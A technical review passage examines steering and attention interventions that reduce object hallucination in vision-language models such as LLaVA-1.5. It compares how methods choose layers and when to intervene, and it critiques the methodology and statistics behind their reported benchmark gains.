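VISTA has some of the best evidence of this kind. Li, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to list objects that were visible in an image but missing from the model's caption, then tracked where the words for those objects ranked among all possible next words. In the unmodified model, they typically ranked around 5,000th out of 32,000. Steering moved them up and moved hallucinated words down, especially later in the caption. If steering only made the model more cautious, it would not favour objects the model had left out. But the words remained far from the top, and a better average rank does not mean that the model mentions them.

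VTI's image vector raised object recall from 75.2 to 78.6 while lowering CHAIR-s, which also suggests that it does more than make the model cautious. Its text vector shifted attention from the generated text to the image, but this is weaker evidence because the extra attention may go to attention sinks.

For yes/no questions, accuracy and recall together show how steering affected each kind of object. The following figures for LLaVA-1.5 follow from the POPE results that Yin and colleagues report, averaged over the three settings:

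| Images | Version | Present objects confirmed (%) | Absent objects wrongly confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | Unmodified | 72.8 | 10.0 |
| MSCOCO | VTI | 82.1 | 9.1 |
| MSCOCO | Yin and colleagues' method | 86.6 | 13.0 |
| GQA | Unmodified | 79.1 | 22.5 |
| GQA | Yin and colleagues' method | 87.5 | 17.0 |

Neither method simply made the model more cautious. On MSCOCO images, Yin and colleagues' method made it say "yes" more often to both kinds of question, so part of the gain comes from a lower threshold for answering "yes". On GQA, another image collection, both error rates fell, as one would expect if the model used the image better. The low starting scores on MSCOCO make it harder to tell how much the vectors contributed.

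A vector can change what the model reports even when the image doesn't support the new report. For example, a vector that makes the model more likely to say "fork" may do so whether or not the image contains a fork. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding vectors for particular concepts while the model processed images without those concepts. The vectors worked better in natural scenes than on white images or random noise, which means steering was best at producing a false report when the scene made it plausible.

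It is also possible that any large enough change to the hidden state corrects a model's habitual error. *Prior Directions* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with screenshots of software. Four models had to choose which of four regions contained a target, while the prompt gave an outdated location. This misleading text changed 4% to 34% of the answers that were correct without it to wrong ones, compared with 1.5% to 4% for irrelevant text. For each screenshot, Gong and colleagues recorded how the misleading text shifted the hidden state relative to irrelevant text. They then removed part of that shift along 16 directions they had found on other examples.

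| Edit | Correct answers restored, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| Along the 16 directions | 60 |
| Along directions from shuffled pairs | 59 |
| Part of the shuffled edit perpendicular to the 16 directions, scaled to the same size | 20 |
| Random edit of the same size | 7 |

The direction of an edit matters more than its size. Shuffled pairs worked almost as well as correct pairs because the edits they produced still pointed in largely the same direction. Correct pairing helped describe how hidden states change on new examples, but it hardly affected the answers.

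Weakening the influence of misleading text did not always make the model follow the image. After the main edit, no model gave the outdated answer, but in 6 of the 66 cases the model switched to a different wrong region. Four of those six came from InternVL3.5-8B, which had only 11 cases. The experiment also had an advantage over ordinary use because it compared each screenshot with a run in which the model had answered correctly, so the edit moved the hidden state toward one known to work.

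The main comparisons for VTI, VISTA and Activation Steering Decoding do not include random edits of equal size, which would be easy to add to tests on captions. For VISTA, steering with the vector from a different image would be an even more informative control. If a vector from a photograph of a beach reduced hallucinations about a kitchen as well as the kitchen's own vector did, it could not be supplying details of the kitchen. Its effect would have to come from something the two vectors share, such as a signal that an image is present or a push toward shorter or more cautious captions.

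## Choosing the layers to change

The same intervention can help in some layers and make the output much worse in others. Jana and colleagues steer LLaVA-1.5-7B toward higher image logits in a block of layers that ends at layer 27. On the adversarial setting of POPE, the unmodified model had an F1 of 82.1. With steering, F1 was 83.0 when the block began at layer 12 and 59.2 when it began at layer 0. Researchers choose layers either from a theory of what each part of the model does or by measuring the effect of changing each part. The theories disagree, so measurement is usually the better guide, although it is easy to do badly.

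### What the layers seem to do

Wang and colleagues divide LLaVA-1.5-7B into four stages, according to how its attention changes from layer to layer when it writes an object word.

| Layers | Attention | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | High on both image and text | Gathering context |
| 3–19 | Mostly on text | Processing text |
| 20–27 | Image attention rises and dominates | Finding evidence for candidate objects |
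| 28–32 | Image attention falls and text attention rises | Organising the wording |

The roles are interpretations, because how much attention a layer gives the image does not show what the layer contributes. The stages also apply only to object words. For other words, attention to the image is very low after the first two layers.

Other studies of the LLaVA-1.5 models identify different layers. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold*, find the best visual focus near the middle of the model. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, single out layer 24, counting from 0. Two groups discussed earlier worked on the last quarter of the layers.

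| Study | Layers | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 5–18 | Image attention differs between real and hallucinated words |
| Yang and colleagues | 14 | Attention falls on relevant regions |
| Wang and colleagues | 20–27 | Object words give the image the most attention |
| Song and Yoo | 24 | The most attended patches depend most on the question |
| Chan and colleagues | 25–32 | Moving attention changes yes/no answers |
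| Yin and colleagues | 30 and 31 | Head outputs differ most between contrasting inputs |

The range from Jiang and colleagues lies almost entirely within the stage that Wang and colleagues describe as dominated by text, but both claims can be right because they rest on different measurements. A layer can put a small share of its attention on the image and still pass on most of the visual information that a word needs. A larger share in a later layer may go to attention sinks or bring in evidence that the hidden state already contains.

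Yes/no questions also differ from captioning in how the model can use visual evidence. A yes/no question names the object after the image, so the question's tokens can gather visual evidence about that object while the model processes the prompt, and the answer can then draw on them. In captioning, no earlier token names an object that the model has not yet mentioned, so this help is missing. This may be why Chan and colleagues could remove all image attention from the last eight layers with almost no loss of accuracy on yes/no questions. The same change might do more harm to captions.

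The late peaks that Yin and colleagues report could simply reflect the different words at the end of the contrasted inputs, since the last layers prepare the next word. Large differences in those layers need not mean that the model judges truth or perceives objects there.

### Correcting late layers with an earlier one

Yang and colleagues argue that the model attends to the right part of the image in its middle layers but stops doing so in later ones. They examined attention from the last token of the prompt on 100 MSCOCO images. In each layer, they separated "visually sensitive" heads, whose image attention is more than one standard deviation above the layer's mean, from "insensitive" heads, whose image attention is more than one standard deviation below it. In the middle layers, the sensitive heads focused on relevant objects. Toward the end of the model, attention resembled that of the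 insensitive heads in the first layer, which Yang and colleagues regard as noise.

Their method, Cross-Layer Visual Anchors (CLVA), has three steps:

1. It averages the attention maps of the sensitive heads in layer 14 and marks the patches that stand more than two standard deviations above the map's mean. These are the positive anchors.
2. It does the same with the insensitive heads in the first layer to find the negative anchors.
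3. In later layers, it multiplies the attention that text tokens give to each image token $j$ by

$$1+14\,Z_{\text{pos}}(j)-0.9\,Z_{\text{neg}}(j)$$

and rescales the weights. Each $Z$ is 1 for a marked patch and 0 for any other.

Before rescaling, a positive anchor therefore gets 15 times its former weight, a negative anchor gets a tenth, and a patch that is both gets 14.1 times. If a sink on a blank wall stands out in both maps, the method amplifies it almost as much as it does a relevant object.

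CLVA lowered CHAIR-s for LLaVA-1.5 from 53.0 to 48.0. It also raised object recall from 76.7 to 80.2, so the improvement did not come from captions mentioning fewer objects. (The paper's table swaps the labels of the two CHAIR scores.) CLVA raised the average F1 on POPE across three image collections from 84.3 to 85.7.

The evidence that drift causes hallucination is weaker. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar attention maps, so similarity to layer 14 would fall with distance from it in any case. The growing similarity to the first layer is stronger evidence, but Yang and colleagues averaged it over images without separating hallucinated from correct answers. They also reversed the method, weakening the positive anchors and strengthening the negative ones. This should make any drift worse, but F1 on POPE's random setting fell only from 84.6 to 83.7.

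Song and Yoo found some independent evidence of a milder drift. In unmodified LLaVA-1.5, the relevant region received 77% as much attention in the final layer as at its peak in the middle layers.

### Sweeping through the layers

In a layer sweep, researchers apply the same intervention to one layer at a time and compare the results, so the choice of layer does not rely on these theories. Song and Yoo's sweep is especially useful because they also tested a layer chosen in advance and a random image region.

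Their method, Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis (SAGE), first marks a region of interest by keeping the image patches that a separate vision network scores highest. This network can be CLIP, ViT or DINOv3. CLIP scores patches by their similarity to the question, while ViT and DINOv3 pick out conspicuous regions regardless of the question. SAGE then adds 5 to the attention logits of the marked image tokens and subtracts 2 from those of the others, in every head of the chosen layer. This multiplies the ratio of a marked patch's attention weight to an unmarked one's by $e^7$, or about 1,100, by the logit arithmetic given earlier.

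Song and Yoo tried sets of two and three layers on TextVQA, which asks questions about text in photographs. They grouped the sets by depth and averaged the accuracy in each group:

| Layers changed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Two very early | 19.2 |
| Two, including early layers | 49.9 |
| Two middle | 62.0 |
| One middle, one final | 62.6 |
| Two final | 62.4 |
| Three very early | 2.4 |
| Three middle | 62.1 |
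| Three final | 62.4 |

The earliest layers were clearly the wrong ones to change, since changing layers 1, 2 and 3 together gave an accuracy of 1.1%. Among the middle and final layers, the choice hardly mattered.

The paper labels these results "LLaVA-1.5" without giving the model's size. They match the 13B model, whose best single layer reached 61.9%, rather than the 7B model, which reached 55.4%. But the 13B model has 40 layers, so the "final" pair, layers 28 and 31, would be about three-quarters of the way through the model, and the test may not have included the last few layers.

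Early changes probably do so much damage for two reasons. First, every later layer builds on the results of the early ones. Song and Yoo also found that some early layers are especially sensitive to being skipped entirely. Second, SAGE changes the attention of every token in the layer, including the image tokens. In an early layer, this disrupts the exchange of information between patches before the question has influenced the answer.

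### A layer chosen in advance

Song and Yoo chose a layer without using correct answers by looking for the one where attention depends most on the question. In their example, a photograph shows a menu board and a clock. Attention in the middle layers goes to the menu board for a question about the price of an espresso and to the clock for a question about the time. Attention in the first and last layers stays on nearly the same patches for both questions.

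Overlap is measured between the 5% of image tokens that get the most attention for one question and the 5% that get the most for another. It is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each set has about 29 tokens. If two questions share 20 of them, the overlap is 20/38, or 0.53. If they share 5, it is 5/53, or 0.09. A low value means the layer attends to different parts of the image for different questions.

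Their second measure shows how far a single pattern dominates the logits. They stack the image logits from many questions and steps into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_j$ and compute

$$\rho_1=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

which equals 1 when every row is a multiple of the same pattern. The formula does not subtract each row's mean, so a constant shared by all image logits can raise $\rho_1$ without affecting how attention is divided among the patches. In practice, the two measures rose and fell together across layers, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.94. Both were lowest at layer 24.

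With LLaVA-1.5-7B, Song and Yoo compared this fixed layer with the layer that scored best on each benchmark. They also applied the change at layer 24, with the same strength, to random patches. The last three columns give the change from the unmodified model in points:

| Benchmark | Unmodified score | Best layer on the benchmark | Layer 24 | Layer 24, random patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 44.0 | +11.4 | +10.6 | −0.9 |
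| GQA | 57.1 | +5.7 | +5.2 | −0.1 |
| POPE accuracy | 72.7 | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| POPE F1 | 69.3 | +3.7 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| ScienceQA | 68.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| MMVP, both questions in a pair correct | 35.6 | +2.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

GQA tests reasoning about objects and their relations, ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions, and MMVP uses pairs of images that differ in small details.

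The gains on TextVQA and GQA are convincing because they barely depend on using the test questions to choose the layer, and they vanish when the method emphasizes random patches instead. The method evidently helps when the answer lies in a small part of the image that another network can find. The comparison with random patches shows that the choice of region matters, but not that the choice of layer 24 does. Since middle and final layers gave similar results in the earlier test, another layer after the early ones might work just as well.

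The benefit for object hallucination is slight. At the fixed layer, F1 on POPE rose by 0.6 points from an unusually low baseline. Without intervention, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 83.6 in the tests by Jana and colleagues and 84.3 in those by Yang and colleagues.

### Why choosing on the test benchmark overstates the gain

The measured gain from changing layer $l$ is the true gain $\delta_l$ plus a chance error $\varepsilon_l$ that depends on the sample of questions. Picking the layer with the highest measured gain favours layers with lucky errors:

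$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_l(\delta_l+\varepsilon_l)\big]\ \ge\ \max_l\delta_l$$

Suppose no layer has a real effect and an intervention changes a fraction $d$ of the $n$ results, with improvements and failures equally likely. The standard deviation of the measured gain is then $\sqrt{d/n}$. If the errors of 32 layers are independent and roughly normal, the best layer will appear to gain about 2.07 standard deviations on average.

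| Test | Results changed | Standard deviation (points) | Apparent gain of the best of 32 layers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 yes/no questions | 5% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 500 captions, scored by CHAIR-s | 20% | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 captions, scored by CHAIR-s | 20% | 4.5 | 9.3 |

The percentages of changed results are invented but not extreme. In practice, neighbouring layers often change the same answers, so their errors are not independent and the bias is smaller. The bias is still large enough to matter, because many published improvements in CHAIR-s are below ten points.

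Song and Yoo's figures fit this pattern. On TextVQA, where the effect is large, the fixed layer gained 10.6 points and the best layer gained 11.4. The fixed layer gained 0.6 points on POPE F1, compared with 3.7 for the best layer, and 0.1 on the MMVP pairs, compared with 2.2. Part of the gap could be real, because tasks may need different layers. Only a test on new questions could distinguish a layer's real advantage from luck.

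Song and Yoo's choice of layers for the 13B model seems to depend partly on chance. On the original version of MMVP, the best layer with a CLIP region was 18 when they scored each question separately and 6 when they scored pairs. With a ViT region, the best layers were 2 and 18, respectively. Both scores come from answers to the same questions, so such large differences are hard to explain by what the layers do. Song and Yoo rightly describe the results from the best layers as an upper bound.

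### The score can choose the wrong layer

A sweep finds the layer that maximises a particular score, and the score may reward something other than better vision. The sweep by Jana and colleagues is an example. If half of the questions are about objects that are present, their accuracy and F1 figures imply the following for the adversarial setting of POPE:

| First layer changed | F1 | Present objects confirmed (%) | Absent objects wrongly confirmed (%) |
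|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 75.2 | 8.1 |
| 0 | 59.2 | 51.0 | 21.2 |
| 6 | 77.4 | 90.5 | 43.4 |
| 12 | 83.0 | 79.9 | 12.6 |
| 16 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 79.6 | 69.4 | 5.1 |

Starting at layer 12 gave the best F1, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The model said "yes" to about 5% more of the objects that were present and about 5% more of those that were absent, so this setting had mainly made it more likely to say "yes". Starting later made it more cautious. Someone choosing the starting layer by F1 would pick layer 12 even if no setting had improved the model's use of the image.

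The comparison also changes total steering strength along with position, because a block from layer 0 to 27 has 28 layers and a block from layer 20 to 27 has eight.

Jana and colleagues chose their settings on the adversarial questions, so their result on those questions is slightly optimistic. With the same settings, CHAIR-s fell from 47.8 to 40.0 on captions, which they had not used to choose them. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points on POPE's random questions and 1.6 points on its popular questions.

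A range of layers that is essential in one model may matter little in another. In Qwen-VL-Chat, the choice of starting layer made little difference. F1 stayed between 83.3 and 83.9 whether the block began at layer 0, 5, 9, 12 or 15, compared with 81.9 for the unmodified model.

### Removing heads to find the layers that matter

A sweep needs a full set of generated answers for every layer. Dang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Locate-then-Sparsify*, instead look for the layers that contribute most to known hallucinations. They take a hallucinated word $y$, set the output of one attention head to zero, and measure how much less probable the word becomes. A layer's score is the sum over its heads:

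$$s^l=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid\text{head }h\text{ of layer }l\text{ set to zero})}$$

If removing one head lowers the probability of "fork" from 0.4 to 0.2, that head adds $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the log-probability of "fork". If removing another head raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.5, that head subtracts 0.22. Removing heads one at a time can miss heads that have the same effect, because removing either one alone may change little.

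For captions, Dang and colleagues take a weighted average of the scores over the words of a sentence that contains a hallucination. They give double weight to hallucinated words, and to periods and words such as "additional", which often precede a hallucination. They also weight later words more than earlier ones.

They then drop every layer that scores below half the average. The remaining layers get a steering strength of

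$$\lambda_l=\lambda\Big(1+\frac{s^l}{\sum_k s^k}\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the original strength and the sum covers the layers they keep. The fractions add up to one, so the adjustment is small. With 20 layers of equal score, each gets a strength of $1.05\lambda$. Even a layer with 15% of the total gets only $1.15\lambda$. In effect, the method switches layers on or off.

Dang and colleagues used it with Nullu and VTI, which ordinarily change all layers equally. The results for Nullu on LLaVA-1.5-7B show how much depends on the examples used for scoring:

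| Choice of layers | CHAIR-s |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 53.0 |
| All layers, equal strength | 50.2 |
| Scored on the full calibration set | 46.8 |
| Scored on GQA images | 49.5 |
| Scored on Antidote, a separate hallucination dataset | 49.8 |
| Scored without extra weight on hallucinated words | 52.0 |

The last row suggests that the scores contain something specific to hallucinated words, since treating all words alike removed the benefit. But the benefit transferred poorly between datasets. Choosing layers on the full set, which includes MSCOCO captions, beat equal steering by 3.4 points, while choosing them on GQA beat it by only 0.7.

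The study lacks a comparison with random layers. Steering the same number of randomly chosen layers at the same strengths would show whether the scores matter or whether leaving some layers alone is enough to help. The threshold is also open to question, because Dang and colleagues compared different values on the same benchmark as the main result. CHAIR-s was 49.5 with the threshold at 0.3 times the average score, 46.8 at 0.5, 47.6 at 0.7 and 49.1 at 0.9.

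With VTI, choosing layers lowered CHAIR-s much further, from 47.4 to 35.8. Captions also became shorter, from 88.9 to 82.2, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Finding where correct and incorrect states separate

The third approach looks for a layer whose hidden states differ between correct and incorrect answers. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REVIS*, combine this with a new kind of steering vector. They begin with two differences, each averaged over 100 examples:

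$$v_{\text{raw}}=\mathbb{E}\big[h(\text{image, true caption})-h(\text{no image, true caption})\big]$$

$$v_{\text{prior}}=\mathbb{E}\big[h(\text{no image, false caption})-h(\text{no image, refusal})\big]$$

The first should capture what the image contributes. The second should capture the tendency to describe things without seeing them, since a refusal such as "I don't see any image here" is the right response when there is no image. REVIS then removes from the first vector whatever points along the second:

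$$v_\perp=v_{\text{raw}}-\frac{v_{\text{raw}}\cdot v_{\text{prior}}}{\lVert v_{\text{prior}}\rVert^2}\,v_{\text{prior}}$$

For example, if $v_{\text{raw}}=(3,1)$ and $v_{\text{prior}}=(1,1)$, the result is $(3,1)-2\times(1,1)=(1,-1)$, which is at right angles to $(1,1)$.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the raw vector made the model repeat itself or output nothing at a strength of about 0.7, whereas the output remained stable at higher strengths with the corrected vector. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the removal of the language prior, but the corrected vector's shorter length may also contribute. Removing a component shortens the vector from 3.16 to 1.41 in the example, and the formula does not restore its length, so the same nominal strength changes the hidden state less. Comparing vectors of equal length would separate the two explanations. The second difference contrasts captions with refusals,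 so it also reflects their wording, not only unsupported guessing.

To choose the layer, REVIS asks the model yes/no questions about objects in 100 MSCOCO training images and saves the hidden states behind its right and wrong answers. The risk of a hidden state is its negative cosine similarity to the vector:

$$R(h)=-\cos(h,\,v_\perp)$$

REVIS searches backward from the last layer and chooses the first one where wrong answers have a higher average risk than right ones. It then sets a threshold from the risks of the correct calibration answers at that layer, using the 80th percentile for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. While the model writes, REVIS adds the vector only when the risk exceeds the threshold. Without the threshold, LLaVA-1.5 repeated itself endlessly.

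The stopping rule accepts any positive difference. If the average differences in the last three layers were 0.05, 0.002 and −0.01, in order of depth, the rule would choose the second layer, although the first separates the answers far better. The algorithm in the appendix adds a line that picks the layer with the largest difference instead. The two versions can give different layers, so anyone reproducing REVIS has to decide which version to use.

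Wu and colleagues also compared neighbouring layers directly:

| Layer changed | LLaVA-1.5: CHAIR-s | LLaVA-1.5: POPE F1 | LLaVA-NeXT: CHAIR-s | LLaVA-NeXT: POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 84.5 | 30 | 87.6 |
| 27 | broken | 79.4 | 27 | 87.6 |
| 28 | 33 | 76.3 | 27 | 87.6 |
| 29 | 41 | 83.1 | 27 | 87.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 86.3 | 26 | 88.6 |
| 31 | 51 | 72.0 | 29 | 87.6 |

In LLaVA-1.5, moving the intervention by one layer can turn an improvement into a large loss. The appendix gives the chosen layer as "Layer 31", the second to last, while this table lists the same results under layer 30. Both are correct if the appendix counts from 1 and the table counts from 0. Someone who took 31 from the appendix but counted from 0 would steer the last layer and lose more than 12 points of F1 on POPE.

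LLaVA-NeXT was much less sensitive. Steering four of the five layers left its POPE scores identical to the unmodified model's, so it apparently changed few or no answers. The CHAIR-s figures come from only 100 captions, so a difference of a few points is uninformative. LLaVA-1.5's drop from 54 to 30 is too large to dismiss for that reason, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's drop from 31 to 25 amounts to six captions.

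A layer where states separate cleanly is not always a good place to steer. In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) studied how three models handle ambiguous questions, such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. They built vectors meant to make a model ask which man the user means, or answer for each of them. A simple classifier became almost perfect at telling such responses from answers about one man between layers 12 and 16, and still was in layers 20 to 24.

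Separability alone therefore could not have distinguished layer 16 from layer 21. To choose, Riedler and colleagues added the vector at each layer, once with a strength of +1 and once with −1, and measured how much more often the model gave the desired kind of response with the positive sign. On separate development questions, layer 21 had the largest effect of any single layer, and layers 20 to 24 had the largest of any block of five. Even at these layers, steering had only a limited effect without a suitable instruction in the prompt.

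### Data, cost and transfer

| Method | Calibration data | Computation | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer sweep | Labelled images or questions | A full set of answers for each layer | Best layers vary between models and benchmarks |
| Song and Yoo's overlap measure | Several questions per image, no answers | Recording attention in each layer | One fixed layer worked on several benchmarks |
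| Dang and colleagues' scores | 200 hallucinated examples | One to two hours on an A100 graphics processor | Weaker when the calibration images differ |
| REVIS | 100 caption pairs and 100 images | Recording hidden states for these examples | Chosen layers lie near the end in several models |

Dang and colleagues measured about 1.3 seconds per answer with unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B. At that speed, a sweep that generates 200 captions for each of 32 layers would take a little over two hours, about as long as their own scoring took. Obtaining the labels often takes more effort than running the sweep, since CHAIR works only on images whose objects someone has already listed.

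The best layer number in one model may not be the best in another. REVIS selected layer 27 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and layer 62, the third from last, in the 32B version. Jana and colleagues used layers 12 to 27 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 9 to 30 in Qwen-VL-Chat. Dividing the layer number by the model's total number of layers gives a reasonable starting point, but Song and Yoo have not tested whether the same relative depth works in another model without measuring again. When they fixed one layer in each of four model families, the gains were 1.6 points on TextVQA and 2.6 on GQA, well below the 10.6 and 5.2 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B alone.

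Layer scores for a single model may be easier to reuse across intervention methods. Dang and colleagues applied the same scores to both Nullu and VTI and improved CHAIR-s with each.

### Keeping calibration and test images apart

Several of these studies blur the line between choosing and testing. Yang and colleagues chose their anchor layers on the MSCOCO validation set, which also supplied their 500 test captions. Riedler and colleagues provide a better model, with separate data for building vectors, choosing layers and testing. For object hallucination, a similar procedure could run as follows:

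1. **Split the images first.** Put each image in only one of three groups, for building the vector, choosing the layer and final testing. Splitting by question is not enough, because POPE asks six questions about each image.
2. **Check the layer numbers.** Besides where the count starts, record whether the code changes the input or the output of a layer. Changing one known layer and confirming that all earlier hidden states stay the same will catch most mistakes.
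3. **Set the rule in advance.** For example, choose the lowest CHAIR-s among settings that keep object recall within one point of the unmodified model. For yes/no questions, use accuracy and limit how far the yes-rate may move.
4. **Narrow the range cheaply.** Overlap between questions or separation of hidden states can suggest candidates. The very earliest layers deserve particular suspicion, given what happened on TextVQA.
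5. **Sweep on the second group.** Try two or three strengths in each layer, since a strength that suits one layer may be too high for its neighbour. When comparing blocks, keep the number of layers constant.
6. **Prefer a stable range to a single peak.** With 200 captions, of which an intervention changes 20%, the standard deviation is about three points, too much to rank neighbouring layers. Repeating the choice on random halves of the calibration images will show whether it is stable.
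7. **Test once, with controls.** Run the chosen setting on the third group alongside the unmodified model and several random sets of equally many layers at the same strength. If the random sets do as well, the selection method has added nothing, even if the intervention itself works.

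## Deciding when to intervene and how strongly

Without steering, a model gets far more words of a caption right than wrong. An intervention at every step changes the hidden states behind all of them. Where the model would already have chosen the right word, the intervention can't improve the choice and may replace it. If steering spoiled one token in 200, about 39% of 100-token captions would contain at least one new error. Each error stays in the text, and the model bases the rest of its description partly on it.

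Jana and colleagues show this with PAI, which raises attention to the image throughout the caption. Without PAI, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly described people flying kites in a park with cars around it, but with PAI it added a black giraffe statue and a boat. For a photograph of a bathroom, PAI made the model repeat the same phrase about left and right for the sinks and then for the toilets.

These tests also used contrastive decoding, so the attention boost may not be the only cause of the harm. PAI did lower CHAIR-s overall, from 47.8 to 44.3. The harm is clearer on the adversarial setting of POPE. Judging from the reported scores, the model wrongly confirmed 34% of absent objects there, up from 8%, and correctly confirmed 91% of present objects, up from 75%.

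### Correcting only the shortfall

Jana and colleagues' own method, Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering (BRACS), steers only when a measure of visual grounding falls below a threshold. The measure is the mean image logit, which they had found to predict hallucination. For a hidden state $x$ entering a layer, it is

$$h(x)=g\cdot x,\qquad g=\frac{1}{H\,|I|\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{m=1}^{H}\big(W_Q^{(m)}\big)^{\top}\sum_{i\in I}k_i^{(m)}$$

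where $W_Q^{(m)}$ is the matrix that produces the query of head $m$, and $k_i^{(m)}$ is that head's key for image token $i$. The image keys stay the same throughout the answer, so the method adds them up once. At each step, in each of layers 12 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, it then computes

$$\theta=\frac{\max(\tau-h(x),\,0)}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g,\qquad x\leftarrow x+\alpha\,\theta$$

The threshold $\tau$ is −5 and the steering strength $\alpha$ is 1. If $h(x)$ is at least $\tau$, $\theta$ is zero. Otherwise, $\theta$ is the shortest vector that raises $h(x)$ to $\tau$, because $g$ is the direction in which $h$ rises fastest.

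An invented example with two-entry hidden states and $g=(1,2)$, so that $\lVert g\rVert^2=5$, shows both cases:

| | About to write "kites" | About to write "boat" |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state $x$ | (−2, −1) | (1, −4) |
| Image logit $h(x)$ | −4 | −7 |
| Shortfall from −5 | 0 | 2 |
| Correction $\theta$ | (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.8) |
| New hidden state | (−2, −1) | (1.4, −3.2) |
| New image logit | −4 | −5 |

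A shortfall of 0.5 would need a correction only a quarter as long. With $\alpha=1.5$, the second state would overshoot to −4. Reaching the threshold does not guarantee a better word, since the model may still choose "boat" after the remaining layers. The formula also omits the normalisation that LLaVA's language model applies before computing queries, so a correction added before that step will not bring the logit exactly to the threshold.

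On captions of up to 140 tokens, BRACS lowered CHAIR-s with little change in object recall:

| Model and way of choosing words | CHAIR-s before and after | Object recall before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, most probable word | 47.8 → 40.0 | 78.9 → 77.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random sampling | 56.6 → 47.2 | 73.1 → 74.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, beam search | 50.8 → 44.8 | 77.4 → 76.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, most probable word | 46.6 → 40.8 | 75.6 → 77.4 |

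SPIN, which weakens heads that attend little to the image, reached a lower CHAIR-s of 31.0 on Qwen-VL-Chat, but recall fell to 72.4.

Jana and colleagues reduced CHAIR-s by 7.8 points when they changed the hidden state, but by only 1.8 when they changed just the query. They attribute the larger drop to the corrected keys and values, which later tokens can also use. But the vector added to the hidden state also passes directly to later layers, so it can change the next word without acting through attention to the image. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with increased attention to the image.

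The method also doesn't control which patches gain attention. With it, one caption still placed a computer mouse on the wrong side of the keyboard.

### How selective the gate is

On 500 adversarial POPE questions, the BRACS gate was open in an average of 13.5 of the 16 layers, so in practice BRACS steers most of the time and varies the strength. This is hard to reconcile with Jana and colleagues' description of the gate as a true switch.

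The BRACS paper tests the value of the gate by comparing BRACS with a version that steers at every step. For a photograph of a yellow bus, constant steering added a pink cup, two potted plants and a traffic light to the output. The paper describes this version as the limit of an infinitely high threshold, but raising the threshold also makes every correction larger, so the comparison changes the strength of steering as well as its timing. It also uses only one picture.

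They also found 28 questions out of 3,000 on which BRACS kept a correct "yes" that at least one of four constant methods changed to "no". They did not count the questions on which BRACS made a correct answer wrong and another method kept it.

### Steering where the image matters most

*Steer Where It Matters* describes Token-Level Visual-Sensitivity Steering, which uses a different signal. It runs the model with and without the image at every step and measures how far apart the two sets of next-word probabilities are:

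$$\text{VS}_t=D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{with image}}\,\Vert\,P_{\text{without image}}\big)$$

$$\lambda_t=1.5\times\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\text{VS}_t-0.091}{0.293}-2.25\right)$$

The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constants 0.091 and 0.293 are the mean and standard deviation of $\text{VS}_t$ on calibration data. A token with average sensitivity gets a steering strength of 0.14, and one with $\text{VS}_t=1$ gets 1.05. A further cap lowers the strength when the model is already confident.

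The method is based on the observation that the image strongly affects only a few tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the most sensitive 5% of calibration tokens become at least ten times more or less likely when the image is present. However, the reported cutoff for the least sensitive 5% is a factor of about 1.5. That would mean the image noticeably affects nearly every token, so its influence may be less sparse than claimed.

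The ablation is more convincing than that for BRACS, because it keeps the steering vector the same and changes only the strength schedule:

| Model | Strength | POPE accuracy | AMBER coverage | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 85.1 | 50.3 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Fixed | 88.7 | 44.5 | 28.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adaptive | 89.8 | 51.8 | 19.7 |
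| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 86.9 | 51.6 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Fixed | 87.0 | 48.9 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adaptive | 87.3 | 51.2 | 16.7 |

Fixed steering made both models mention fewer of the objects present in the image. Adaptive steering recovered most or all of that loss and reduced hallucinations further. A good control would assign the same steering strengths to random steps. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from gentler steering on average, not from choosing the right words to steer.

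The two triggers are nearly opposite. BRACS steers when attention to the image is weak, while this method steers hardest when the image has a large effect on the prediction. If the model writes "fork" only because the preceding text makes it likely, the word would be about as likely without the image, so its sensitivity would be low and it would get little steering. Yet in the study, hallucinated object words received more steering on average than correct ones. Perhaps the image often makes the hallucinated word less likely, but not by enough to prevent it. Sensitivity would then be high, and steering toward the image could lower the word's probability enough.

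### Steering when the model is uncertain

Context-aware Attention Intervention (CAI), which Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*, propose, acts when a late layer has not settled on a word. It applies the logit lens to the previous layer and computes the entropy of the resulting probabilities $p$. In layers after a chosen starting point, it changes the image logits if

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)>\gamma$$

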